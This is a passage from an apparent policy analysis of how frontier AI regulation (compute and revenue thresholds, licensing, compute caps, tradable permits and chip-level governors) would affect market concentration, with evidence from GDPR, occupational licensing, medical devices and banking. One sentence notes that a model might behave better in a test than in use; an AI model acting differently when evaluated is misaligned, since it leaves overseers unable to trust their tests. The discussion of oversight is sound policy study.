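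Lawmakers have tried several fixes. SB 1047 gained a second condition, that training must have cost at least $100 million. SB 53 has its revenue condition and requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. A dollar threshold also covers more firms over time, though more slowly, because cheaper chips don't push anyone over it. If MiniMax's research spending of $141 million grew 3.5-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training does, it would pass Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold in about a year and a half.

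Raising a compute threshold creates a different problem, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical trend in which algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match an old 10^26 FLOP model after four years with an eighth of the compute. A fixed threshold would then cover an inefficiently trained model and miss an equally capable one, and a higher threshold would miss more of them. A threshold set too low burdens developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that thresholds that create a great deal of demand for audits may also encourage auditors to do them badly.

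### Staying below the line, and changing someone else's model

Any threshold gives firms just below it a reason to stay there. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" at 10^26 FLOP and at $500 million of revenue. How much this matters depends on the cost of crossing. Suppose a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. If crossing the revenue threshold costs $1 million a year, the company needs another $5 million of revenue to be as well off as it was just below $500 million. Hardly any company would stop growing to avoid that. If crossing costs $20 million a year, the company needs another $100 million of revenue, and it might well hold back for a year or two.

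Firms near the threshold are the most likely to challenge the leaders. OpenAI and Google are so far above it that it does not affect their next decision, so a sharp increase in duties at the threshold protects them from challengers, even though they also pay to comply. California and New York made each increase smaller by splitting the duties into two steps. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a firm to hide growth in a second company, but it also means a small laboratory may lose its exemption if a large company buys control of it.

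A compute threshold is easier to avoid than a revenue threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP can stop 5 per cent early and lose very little. It can also spend more on running the model instead of training it, or dispute how to count synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which would burden companies without making anyone safer.

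Modifying a covered model is the cheapest way for a small developer to enter the market, so the rule for modified models may affect competition more than the rule for new ones. If a start-up uses 10^22 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it falls far below any threshold when the law counts only its own compute, but it becomes a frontier developer when the law adds the two totals together.

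California's and New York's laws might cover a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model, if that model is above the compute threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that both laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and other modifications as well as for the original training, which stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. New York exempts companies that only build applications on top of a model. At worst, a start-up that fine-tunes one would owe the short report and the incident notices, because the heavier duties apply only to companies with $500 million of revenue.

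New York's first version looked harsher because it counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, imagines a start-up with $30 million of capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to meet all the Act's requirements. The example probably doesn't work because, according to another law firm, Baker McKenzie, the duties fell on "large developers", who had to have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. The March 2026 amendments replaced these definitions.

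Under the European Commission's clearer guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $40 million or more on rented chips, so few start-ups will cross it unintentionally. ControlAI's application licence would have no such exemption, even for companies whose fixed costs are well below $20 million, the level at which the number of firms in the entry model falls by a third.

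## Competition after licensing and safety rules in other industries

If fixed costs drive out small firms first, as the entry model predicts, the effect should show up in industries that already have licences and safety rules. To measure it, researchers need to compare the regulated industry with a similar case without the rule, such as another country, a neighbouring state, a similar product the rule doesn't cover or, at worst, the same market a few days earlier. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how closely that case matches what the regulated industry would have been like without the rule.

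### Websites and start-ups under Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law limits what firms may do with personal data about EU residents, and fines can reach 4 per cent of a firm's global revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and similar services. They listed the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, a total of more than 27,000 different sites. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor from France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted.

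A week after enforcement began, the average site had cut its suppliers by 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites mostly kept the large suppliers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent, and the index for advertising suppliers rose by 25 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

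Compliance costs at the suppliers can't explain this, because three-quarters of the cuts came within about two days of the deadline. The websites that used the suppliers chose which ones to drop. A website that had to share less data may have kept the largest supplier because its product was better or because it looked legally safer, and Johnson and colleagues cannot separate the two reasons. Either way, a rule can favour large firms through their customers' choices, even if suppliers have no compliance costs.

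By the end of 2018, overall concentration was back within 1 per cent of its starting level, although advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. American sites could not serve as one, because those that target Europeans must also comply. There was only one scan before the deadline, and websites' use of suppliers had grown by about 6 per cent in the previous year, so the recovery could mean either that the effect wore off or that ordinary growth hid it. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about fines.

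In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2026) had the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. They compared EU and non-EU publishers from a year before the law took effect to 20 months after, according to HEC Paris' *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*. The law cut the number of trackers, the tools that follow a site's visitors, by 14.79 per cent relative to the comparison group. The true effect may be larger, because Batikas and colleagues found that websites outside the law's reach also reduced the number of suppliers they used.

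At least part of the rebound in 2018 was probably growth that would have happened anyway. But Miller and colleagues found only a limited effect on trackers in advertising, where Johnson and colleagues found the most lasting change. There is good evidence that concentration rose suddenly, but only weak evidence that the rise was permanent.

The law also created business for companies that sell privacy tools. Websites' use of these tools more than doubled by the end of 2018, but the concentration index for that small market rose from 3,825 to 5,985. A law that requires outside audits of AI models might likewise create business for auditors and make their market more concentrated.

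Market shares don't count firms that never got started. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, looked for evidence of such firms in records of venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones after the GDPR took effect, and by 30.3 per cent for ventures up to three years old. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. Possible reasons include higher costs for handling data and investors' uncertainty about what regulators would accept.

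Comparing Europe with America can exaggerate such a loss. Suppose each has 100 deals a month and the law moves ten from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America 110, so Europe is 18 per cent behind, although it has lost only 10 per cent of its deals. Jia and colleagues got similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world, so American money diverted from Europe is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A bigger limitation is that the data end less than a year after enforcement began.

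A general slump in European technology could also have caused the gap. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, tested this by comparing industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't, in both Europe and the United States, since a slump would presumably hit both kinds. They found a 19.2 per cent relative decline in data-heavy European funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones. Foreign investors without a local partner may have found it harder to judge the new legal risk. This is a bad sign for AI start-ups that need foreign money and must explain to investors what a new regulator is likely to approve.

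### How a minimum standard can enlarge a market

Licensing imposes compliance costs, but it can also set a minimum quality standard. Buyers often can't tell good products from bad ones, and the economist Hayne Leland argued in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that such a standard can make these markets work better.

Suppose, for example, that the quality of sellers' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A seller with quality q will not accept less than q, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5q, so both could gain from a sale. But buyers can judge only the average quality of the products on offer. At a price of p, only sellers with quality up to p take part, so the average quality is p/2 and buyers will pay only 0.75p. Because this is less than p at any price, nobody trades.

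Now suppose a regulator bars everyone with quality below L. The average quality on offer becomes (L + p)/2, and the market settles where buyers are willing to pay the price:

p = 1.5 × (L + p)/2, so p = 3L

With the standard, L, at 20, the price is 60 and 40 per cent of all sellers trade. With L at 33, the price is about 100 and two-thirds of them trade. At that point everyone who meets the standard is already selling, so raising it further only excludes sellers. With L at 80, 20 per cent of sellers are left.

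In this market, a moderate standard lets in good sellers who could not otherwise have proved their quality, but a severe one excludes many of them again. Leland thought standards would do the most good where buyers care a lot about quality and good quality is cheap to provide. He also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard may set it too high. The argument for standards is weaker where buyers can test a product themselves or could learn enough from a voluntary certificate.

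Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, measured both the cost of licensing and the gain in trust. The jobs that need a licence differ between American states. Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico doesn't. The study uses the share of workers in each job and state who hold a licence as a measure of licensing law. It then estimates how employment and pay differ where that share is unusually high for both the job and the state.

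Going from no licensing to full licensing raised wages in an occupation by 15 per cent, cut employment by 29 per cent and delayed young people's entry. Buyers valued licensed workers more, which offset 80 per cent of the price increase. Licensing reduced the occupation's combined value to workers and customers by about 12 per cent. Workers bore 70 per cent of that loss. Where a law exempts people already in the job, later entrants bear the workers' share.

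The main weakness is the assumption that states' licensing choices are arbitrary. A state might license electricians because it has had trouble with bad ones, and the comparison would then make licensing look worse than it is. Kleiner and Soltas also leave out harm to third parties, such as people who walk past an unsafe building site.

The same study contains the best evidence for Leland's side. The more states license an occupation, the more licensing seems to raise what customers are willing to pay. If this pattern extends to both extremes, licensing raises willingness to pay by 50 per cent in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine, where it is worth having, and by nothing in occupations that no state licenses. These figures are extrapolations, because no state has unlicensed doctors for comparison.

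### Medical devices under lighter rules

Medical devices are a closer match for AI models, since a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need clinical evidence and full approval, at an average cost of $75 million. For Class II, a company generally has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes ten months on average. Both costs come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms. For Class I, registering the factory is usually enough.

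The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower regulatory class, often after years of unpredictable delay. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compares the types that moved with three groups that hadn't moved at the time: types with similar histories, types that treat similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved much later. All three comparisons gave broadly similar results.

After twelve types of device moved from Class III to Class II, the number of companies entering the device business for the first time rose by 600 per cent, from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year for each type. Established firms also entered more often. Companies with the least experience of the FDA submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, and those with the most experience about 50 per cent more. To check whether the newcomers were old companies under new names, Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants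 and found that only one was a subsidiary.

When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 per cent and the price of procedures using the devices fell by 32 per cent. The price estimate depends on how procedures are matched to devices. The fall is 32 per cent when a language model does the matching, but 14 per cent when human coders do it.

These markets attracted more firms after the FDA relaxed its review, but they should have shrunk if the review had been keeping up buyers' confidence. This is limited evidence against Leland, because doctors and hospitals can judge a device better than most customers can judge an AI model.

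The study's safety findings are its most surprising and least certain. Serious incidents did not clearly change after the move to Class II, and they fell after the move to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall to greater exposure to lawsuits. Companies lost a legal defence when they no longer needed FDA clearance, and the large ones, which had the most to lose in a lawsuit, put more effort into safety. A later round of deregulation in 2015 did not change exposure to lawsuits and brought no such improvement.

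Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised several doubts about an earlier version in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. He points out that the FDA's incident database took in more kinds of report between 1991 and 1996, around when many devices moved to Class I. Similar trends before the change would then be weaker evidence than they seem. The later version adds other measures of safety, including incidents per procedure for 15 types of device, and reaches the same conclusion. Fiedler also doubts that the Class III results apply to other Class III devices, because the FDA chose unusual ones to move. He accepts that a change of class can have a big effect on entry.

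Rogers also estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes it safer only if the type has been around for more than about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the figure is 63 years. Frontier AI is much newer; OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Even if lighter rules brought more firms into frontier AI, this study would give no reason to expect the products to be as safe.

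### Banks and the price of easier entry

Banking offers cleaner evidence, though it dates from the nineteenth century. Comparing places with many banks to places with few is misleading, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, because a thriving town attracts new banks and borrows more anyway. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) avoids this problem by using an American law of the time. Anyone who opened a bank in a town of more than 6,000 people had to put up twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns just above and just below that threshold should be otherwise similar.

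In the *Journal of Political Economy*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) report that where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and local economies grew more, but the banks also took more risks and were more likely to default. Regulators' higher entry barriers therefore made banks safer but left towns with less credit. The obvious weakness is that the result comes from small towns more than a century ago.

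When fewer firms enter an industry after new regulation, market conditions may be the main cause. After the financial crisis of 2008, the number of new American banks fell from well over 100 a year to less than one, and many people blamed the new rules. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) estimates a model of entry decisions on data from 1976 to 2013. The model implies that at least 75 per cent of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. Regulation, alone or in combination with the weak economy, would then account for at most a quarter. This estimate depends on how well the model explains why people open banks. If the number of frontier AI developers fell similarly after a licensing law, the law's effect would also need to be separated from other causes, such as the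 rapidly rising cost of training.

### What drug approval requires

Many people who want licences for AI models have the FDA's control of new drugs in mind. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe its core as compulsory testing combined with a veto. It works roughly like this:

1. The company tests a molecule on animals and registers it with the FDA before testing it on people.
2. Phase I trials look for toxic effects in people without the disease. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients.
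3. The company submits a massive file of results, and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug.
4. After approval, the FDA can demand more trials, collect reports of harm, change the label or take the drug off the market.

The last step, further study after approval, is weak in practice. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had made 85 commitments to such study, and five years later they had fulfilled 26.

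Most of the cost comes from the trials, not from the FDA's decision. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they keep returning to the FDA and have good reason to behave well in front of it. A good reputation can improve the chance of approval and shorten the wait. This encourages companies to test carefully, but it also favours those with a track record. Rogers's results for inexperienced device makers suggest how much a track record can matter.

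Carpenter and Ezell argue that this kind of regulation depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't yet meet:

- A molecule stays the same after approval. Developers and customers can alter an AI model by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when it becomes a new product.
- Regulators know which harms to look for in a drug, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has comparable statistics for catastrophic harm from AI, and a model might behave better in a test than in use.
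- A failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf. Someone can steal an unreleased model and run it.
- Drug trials take place in hospitals, in front of many outsiders. An AI developer can test a model, or build one, with few outsiders knowing.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval rules for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. AI regulators might also start with lighter rules and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that a severe disaster could happen before regulators have learned enough.

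Their most important point for competition is that approval may work best with few firms, because a regulator can watch a handful of developers and large companies are better able to handle intensive reporting. They say there is reason to believe this but no proof. If they are right, approval partly depends on concentration and may also cause it. A regulator with a manageable number of developers to oversee has little practical reason to want more.

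### From these industries to frontier AI

None of these studies covers an industry with about five leading producers, so their percentages don't apply to AI. The 17 per cent rise in the concentration index after the GDPR was only 25 points, because the index started very low. If one of five equal AI developers left, the index would rise by 500 points. An average effect across thousands of websites or electricians doesn't show whether a particular one of those five would leave.

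Occupational licensing is the poorest guide to frontier developers for the same reason. It is a better guide to ControlAI's application licence, which would cover many small companies that build on other people's models. Even there, a 29 per cent fall would be a pessimistic forecast, because an electrician may train for years to get a licence, while ControlAI wants routine applications approved automatically.

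Because frontier AI requires so much capital, the device results overstate how much approval costs would hurt the leading developers, but they are about right for the followers. A $75 million approval would equal 1.5 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but more than half of what MiniMax spent in a year. Under the entry model, that cost would reduce a market of nine firms like MiniMax to about seven. The sevenfold increase in new device firms is also a poor guide to what lighter rules would do at the frontier. A small company can make a contact lens once the FDA stops requiring trials, but it would still need billions of dollars for chips to compete at the frontier, whatever the law required.

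Delay works in the opposite direction. Ten months is a minor problem for the maker of a device that will sell for decades, but for an AI developer it is as long as the largest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. AI products are also replaced quickly, so a regulator would rarely have the decades of experience with one design that seem to have made lighter rules safe for devices.

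Of these cases, customers' behaviour after the GDPR is probably the best guide to AI, at least for everyday tools. A hospital that might share the blame for a bad model has the same reason to choose a well-known supplier as website owners worried about liability. Official approval could weaken that habit if buyers came to trust an approved model from an unknown company as much as one from Google. Leland makes this argument, which should hold for qualities that buyers care about, such as accurate answers and data privacy.

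It should work much less well for the dangers that frontier rules mainly address. Few customers will pay extra for a model because it refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. A rule against that danger raises developers' costs without adding much to demand, so it is more likely to reduce the number of firms than a rule that protects the buyer. It may still be worth having, because Kleiner and Soltas's 12 per cent loss leaves out this kind of benefit. The old banking law made banks somewhat more stable by making entry harder, and an AI developer with few rivals might likewise have less reason to hurry. But a failing bank ruins its own shareholders along with its depositors, while much of the damage from an AI developer's mistakes could fall on people who never bought its product.

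## Caps on computing power

Unlike audits and paperwork, a compute cap affects the largest developer first. A cap of 10^27 FLOP doesn't constrain a company that could never afford a training run that large, so a cap is the most likely of the proposed controls to make the market less concentrated. It could also make the market more concentrated if the leaders keep advantages that the cap doesn't limit, or if someone has to ration compute.

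### How long a follower needs

Suppose the leading developer reaches 10^27 FLOP and has to stop there. A follower trains its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth as much, and increases its training compute fourfold a year. If K is the cap, C the follower's compute today and g its yearly growth, the follower reaches the cap after t years:

C × g^t = K, so t = ln(K/C) / ln g

If a cap stopped the leader's computing power from growing, a rival with one-twentieth as much would catch up in about 2.2 years (ln 20 / ln 4) by growing fourfold a year. Without a cap, if the leader kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured at the frontier, it would by then have 32 times as much computing power as the rival, up from 20 times.

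The starting point is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. Fourfold annual growth is more doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so not every developer can grow faster than that. The table gives the years needed under other assumptions.

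| Follower's largest run today | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The follower also has to pay for the run. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.2–5.6 billion on rented chips by Denain and Wu's formula. If chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, as Kumar and Manning assumed, the cost falls to $0.4–1.9 billion after 2.2 years. That is still expensive, but because the cap fixes the amount of compute the follower has to match, the cost of catching up falls every year.

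In the entry model, a cap on the size of training runs would stop the fixed cost F from rising with the leaders' revenue. If all of F then fell in line with chip costs for 2.2 years, a market with room for five firms would have room for about nine. In practice F would fall much less, because final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the leader could still use the rest for other ways of staying ahead.

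### What the leader does instead

A leading developer can train many models at the cap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users during 2025. At 30 per cent utilisation, half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had by the end of that year could perform 10^27 FLOP in 45 days. OpenAI could therefore train about eight models a year at the cap and release the best one, while a follower that had just reached the cap might manage only one attempt. Aguirre's accounting rules allow this because discarded trial models don't count towards the total.

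Algorithms and data would also matter more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but that testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Followers can do well in this kind of competition. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export controls on chips gave Chinese developers a strong reason to be efficient, and that DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. "Matched" is a slight overstatement, but a lag of a few months is small for companies with a few per cent of the leaders' research budget.

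How well a small laboratory could do under a cap depends on whether finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of a plan to slow AI down disagreed about this. One expected researchers to find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If so, a small laboratory could overtake the leaders without breaking the cap, which would no longer protect anyone. Another thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case the companies with the most chips for experiments will keep finding the best algorithms. Neither offered much evidence, but an article in Transformer quotes an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who calls experiments essential before an expensive training run.

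The leader also keeps its customers and the chips that serve them. Aguirre's second cap, on the rate at which a model runs, could limit this advantage, depending on how that rate is defined. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human set a model's rate roughly equal to the speed of the cluster running it, so a company could serve more customers by running copies in more clusters. If the cap instead covered all copies of a model together, no model could use more than about 100,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using more than eight times that many to serve its users, so some users would have to move to another model, perhaps a competitor's.

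### Whether any model has passed the cap

If the fivefold trend has held, the largest training run would now use close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, well above the cap. Newer evidence makes a run that large less likely.

*My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations using 8-bit numbers. The estimate is based on what the companies could have done, and doesn't show that either used its chips this way.

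On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures on how the company's models have improved (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a LessWrong post about the article (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the reinforcement learning that follows the main phase of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that, given the word "mostly", Mythos and Fable may have used more. Nesov calculated that Fable used perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a larger run that Anthropic has delayed to January 2027 would use about 1.5 × 10^27.

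Anthropic has therefore probably not released a model above a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it may have been about to train one. These figures don't cover OpenAI or Google, either of which could have used more compute. The cap would then mostly affect the next generation of models. A leading developer that trains with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and increases its compute fourfold a year would reach the cap in about ten months.

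If Anthropic can reach the frontier with 10^26 FLOP, a follower using 5 × 10^25 FLOP is only six months of compute growth behind. Its main disadvantage is that it lacks Anthropic's methods.

### Leads that survive a cap

Secret methods are the advantage that a cap can do least to remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how valuable they are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

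One way to measure such an advantage is effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leader's methods get three times as much out of each operation, a follower at the same cap has a third of the leader's effective compute. Keep the Future Human cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. A follower improving at that rate would need ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2 years, to close a threefold gap if the leader's methods did not improve. The follower can catch up sooner by copying the leader's methods, and the leader has more reason to prevent copying once the cap stops it from winning by spending more on each run.

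A limit on results would restrain a leader with better methods more effectively than a limit on compute, because the leader would reach it with less compute but still have to stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers pause at common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the main phase of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Competition could move to that stage. The proposal is also voluntary, so a follower could ignore it, which would help competition but defeat the proposal's purpose.

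A cap can also give the leading company an advantage if it exempts existing models. Suppose the leader trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP just before a cap of 10^27 takes effect. If the law bans only new training runs, the leader can sell that model for years while nobody else may build one like it. Aguirre's plan would begin this way, with the United States asking companies to stop any new run above the cap. The full plan would also limit the compute behind every output, so the leader would have to withdraw the model.

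The leader could also use the old model to teach new ones. A student model might need only 10^26 FLOP of its own, and if the teacher's compute didn't count toward the cap, the leader could keep releasing better students than anyone else. Aguirre's rules prevent this by counting the teacher's compute, but that restricts followers too. If the leader's best model took 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a follower that learned from it would have only 5 × 10^25 left for everything else. Nobody could legally distil or even fine-tune a model trained at exactly the cap.

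Governments might then lower the cap. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could do so to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, the agency would have to cut the cap by the same factor each year to hold capability steady. If the lower cap applied to old models too, followers would catch up sooner. The follower in the example would reach the falling cap after ln 20 / ln 10, or 1.3 years, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the lower cap applied only to new models, each cut would make the leaders' old models harder to match. Companies that expected a cut would also have a reason to train the largest model they could beforehand.

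### Sharing out scarce compute

Aguirre's caps apply to each model, so nobody has to ration compute. A limit on a country's total compute, however, makes compute scarce, and the way it is allocated can favour some firms over others.

First come, first served favours companies that already have money, land and electricity contracts. It also rewards them for claiming more than they need.

Allocation by past use protects incumbents most directly. In the version that Bornstein and Bedi describe, each firm's allowance is

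A = γ × H

where H is the firm's past use and γ is a factor below 1 that shrinks over time. If γ is 0.8, a leader that used 60 units gets 48, a rival that used 40 gets 32, and a newcomer gets none. The leader keeps 60 per cent of the total however badly it uses it. Between countries, this method would favour the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China.

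Bornstein and Bedi also discuss benchmarking, which ties allowances to current output and to a standard of efficiency. Suppose the standard is 90 units of compute for every million answers. A firm that needs only 60 can sell the other 30, and one that needs 100 has to buy 10. Regulators could reduce the allowance of a firm that behaved like a monopolist. Benchmarking rewards small, efficient companies once they have customers, but a laboratory that has not sold anything yet has no output and so gets no allowance. It therefore suits research less well than running models, which is what Bornstein and Bedi want to make more efficient.

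Anyone can bid in a permit auction, but a dominant firm may have a reason to outbid newcomers. Suppose a company alone in its market earns $10 billion a year in profit, and two competitors would earn $4 billion each. A newcomer would pay up to $4 billion a year for the permits it needs. The incumbent would pay up to $6 billion to stop the newcomer from getting them, because it would lose that much profit if the newcomer entered. Outbidding gets expensive when there are many permits and many possible newcomers, and a limit on each bidder's share of the permits would prevent it.

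If permits are tradable, a newcomer can buy them from firms that value compute less, whatever the original allocation. The leading firm can also buy up permits and leave them unused, which expiry dates and limits on holdings would help prevent. If the government gives permits away based on past use, newcomers have to pay incumbents for them.

Unlike a compliance cost, which adds to the fixed cost F, a permit price raises c, the cost of each unit sold. A firm that uses a hundredth as much compute therefore pays a hundredth as much for permits. The higher unit cost shrinks the market, which may then support fewer firms, but it gives large firms no special advantage.

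*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes weighting permits by risk, so that safer systems cost less to run. A passive tool could then need fewer permits than an autonomous agent of the same size. The paper also proposes spending the auction revenue on AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies, which might create competitors that a cap alone would not.

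### Plan A's permits

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, prompted the argument about algorithms. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the plan relies heavily on tradable permits. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, quotes the main passage, in which the participating countries limit the growth of their robot and compute production to fourfold a year. By 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, add that countries use the compute permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

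Unlike Aguirre's caps, these would not freeze the leaders. Fourfold growth is faster than the present growth in chip sales, and the limit is tight only because, in the scenario, AI is transforming industry by then. Eighty million permits at $200,000 each are worth $16 trillion, roughly the cost of the $45,000 dividend that every American would receive in 2032 under the plan. A government earning that much from the caps would find it hard to lift them.

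Dividing a cap between countries may be harder than dividing it between firms. According to the review, China will probably have more robots than the United States, so a limit per person would cut its lead, while the United States would object to caps based on existing numbers. The positions would probably be reversed for compute, since most of the chips are American.

Plan A predicts a less concentrated market if governments adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the forecast for 2035 as about ten companies with at least a quarter of the leader's compute, spread over three to six countries. By Epoch AI's median estimates, five companies, including the leader, had at least a quarter of the leader's compute at the end of 2025, and all were American. The permits are only part of the reason for the forecast, since countries that join would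 also receive a share of compute and developers would have to publish their research. Astral Codex Ten supports the plan but warns that a less idealistic government might adopt only the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new open-weight models.

Some critics call Plan A central planning, because governments decide how much compute and how many robots the world may have. Plan A argues that cap-and-trade is about the most market-based way to limit anything. It acknowledges that governments would be more involved in AI than they are now, and that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to organise as a market.

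The reply defends the permits fairly well, but it works less well for the rest of the plan. An official who sets the total does not choose which company gets compute or what it does with it, because the price determines both. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario lets "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" decide which training practices to ban. Price plays no part in that decision, and the strongest governments would have the most say over what everyone else may build.

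### Chips that wait for permission

Several plans would enforce a cap through the chips themselves. Keep the Future Human describes how this might work. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key, which lets a remote "governor" identify it and send it instructions that nobody can forge. The governor permits a set amount of computation, after which the chip stops until it receives new permission. If that amount is small, the governor can turn off a model by not renewing permission. The proposal would require regular permission for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s.

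Whoever has the power to renew permission for chips to run is a gatekeeper, even if the law calls the role a technical service. An agency that wants to revoke an ordinary licence has to make a decision, and the company can often keep working while it appeals. When chips need renewed permission, the company has to stop if permission lapses and can appeal only afterwards. A developer whose business could end within a week has good reason to do what the gatekeeper wants, so the gatekeeper may never have to refuse anyone.

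Aguirre notes that the governor would by default be the company that sold the chips. That could harm competition. Google designs AI chips, develops its own models and rents computing power to Anthropic. If Google were the governor of its chips, it could switch off the ones a competitor uses.

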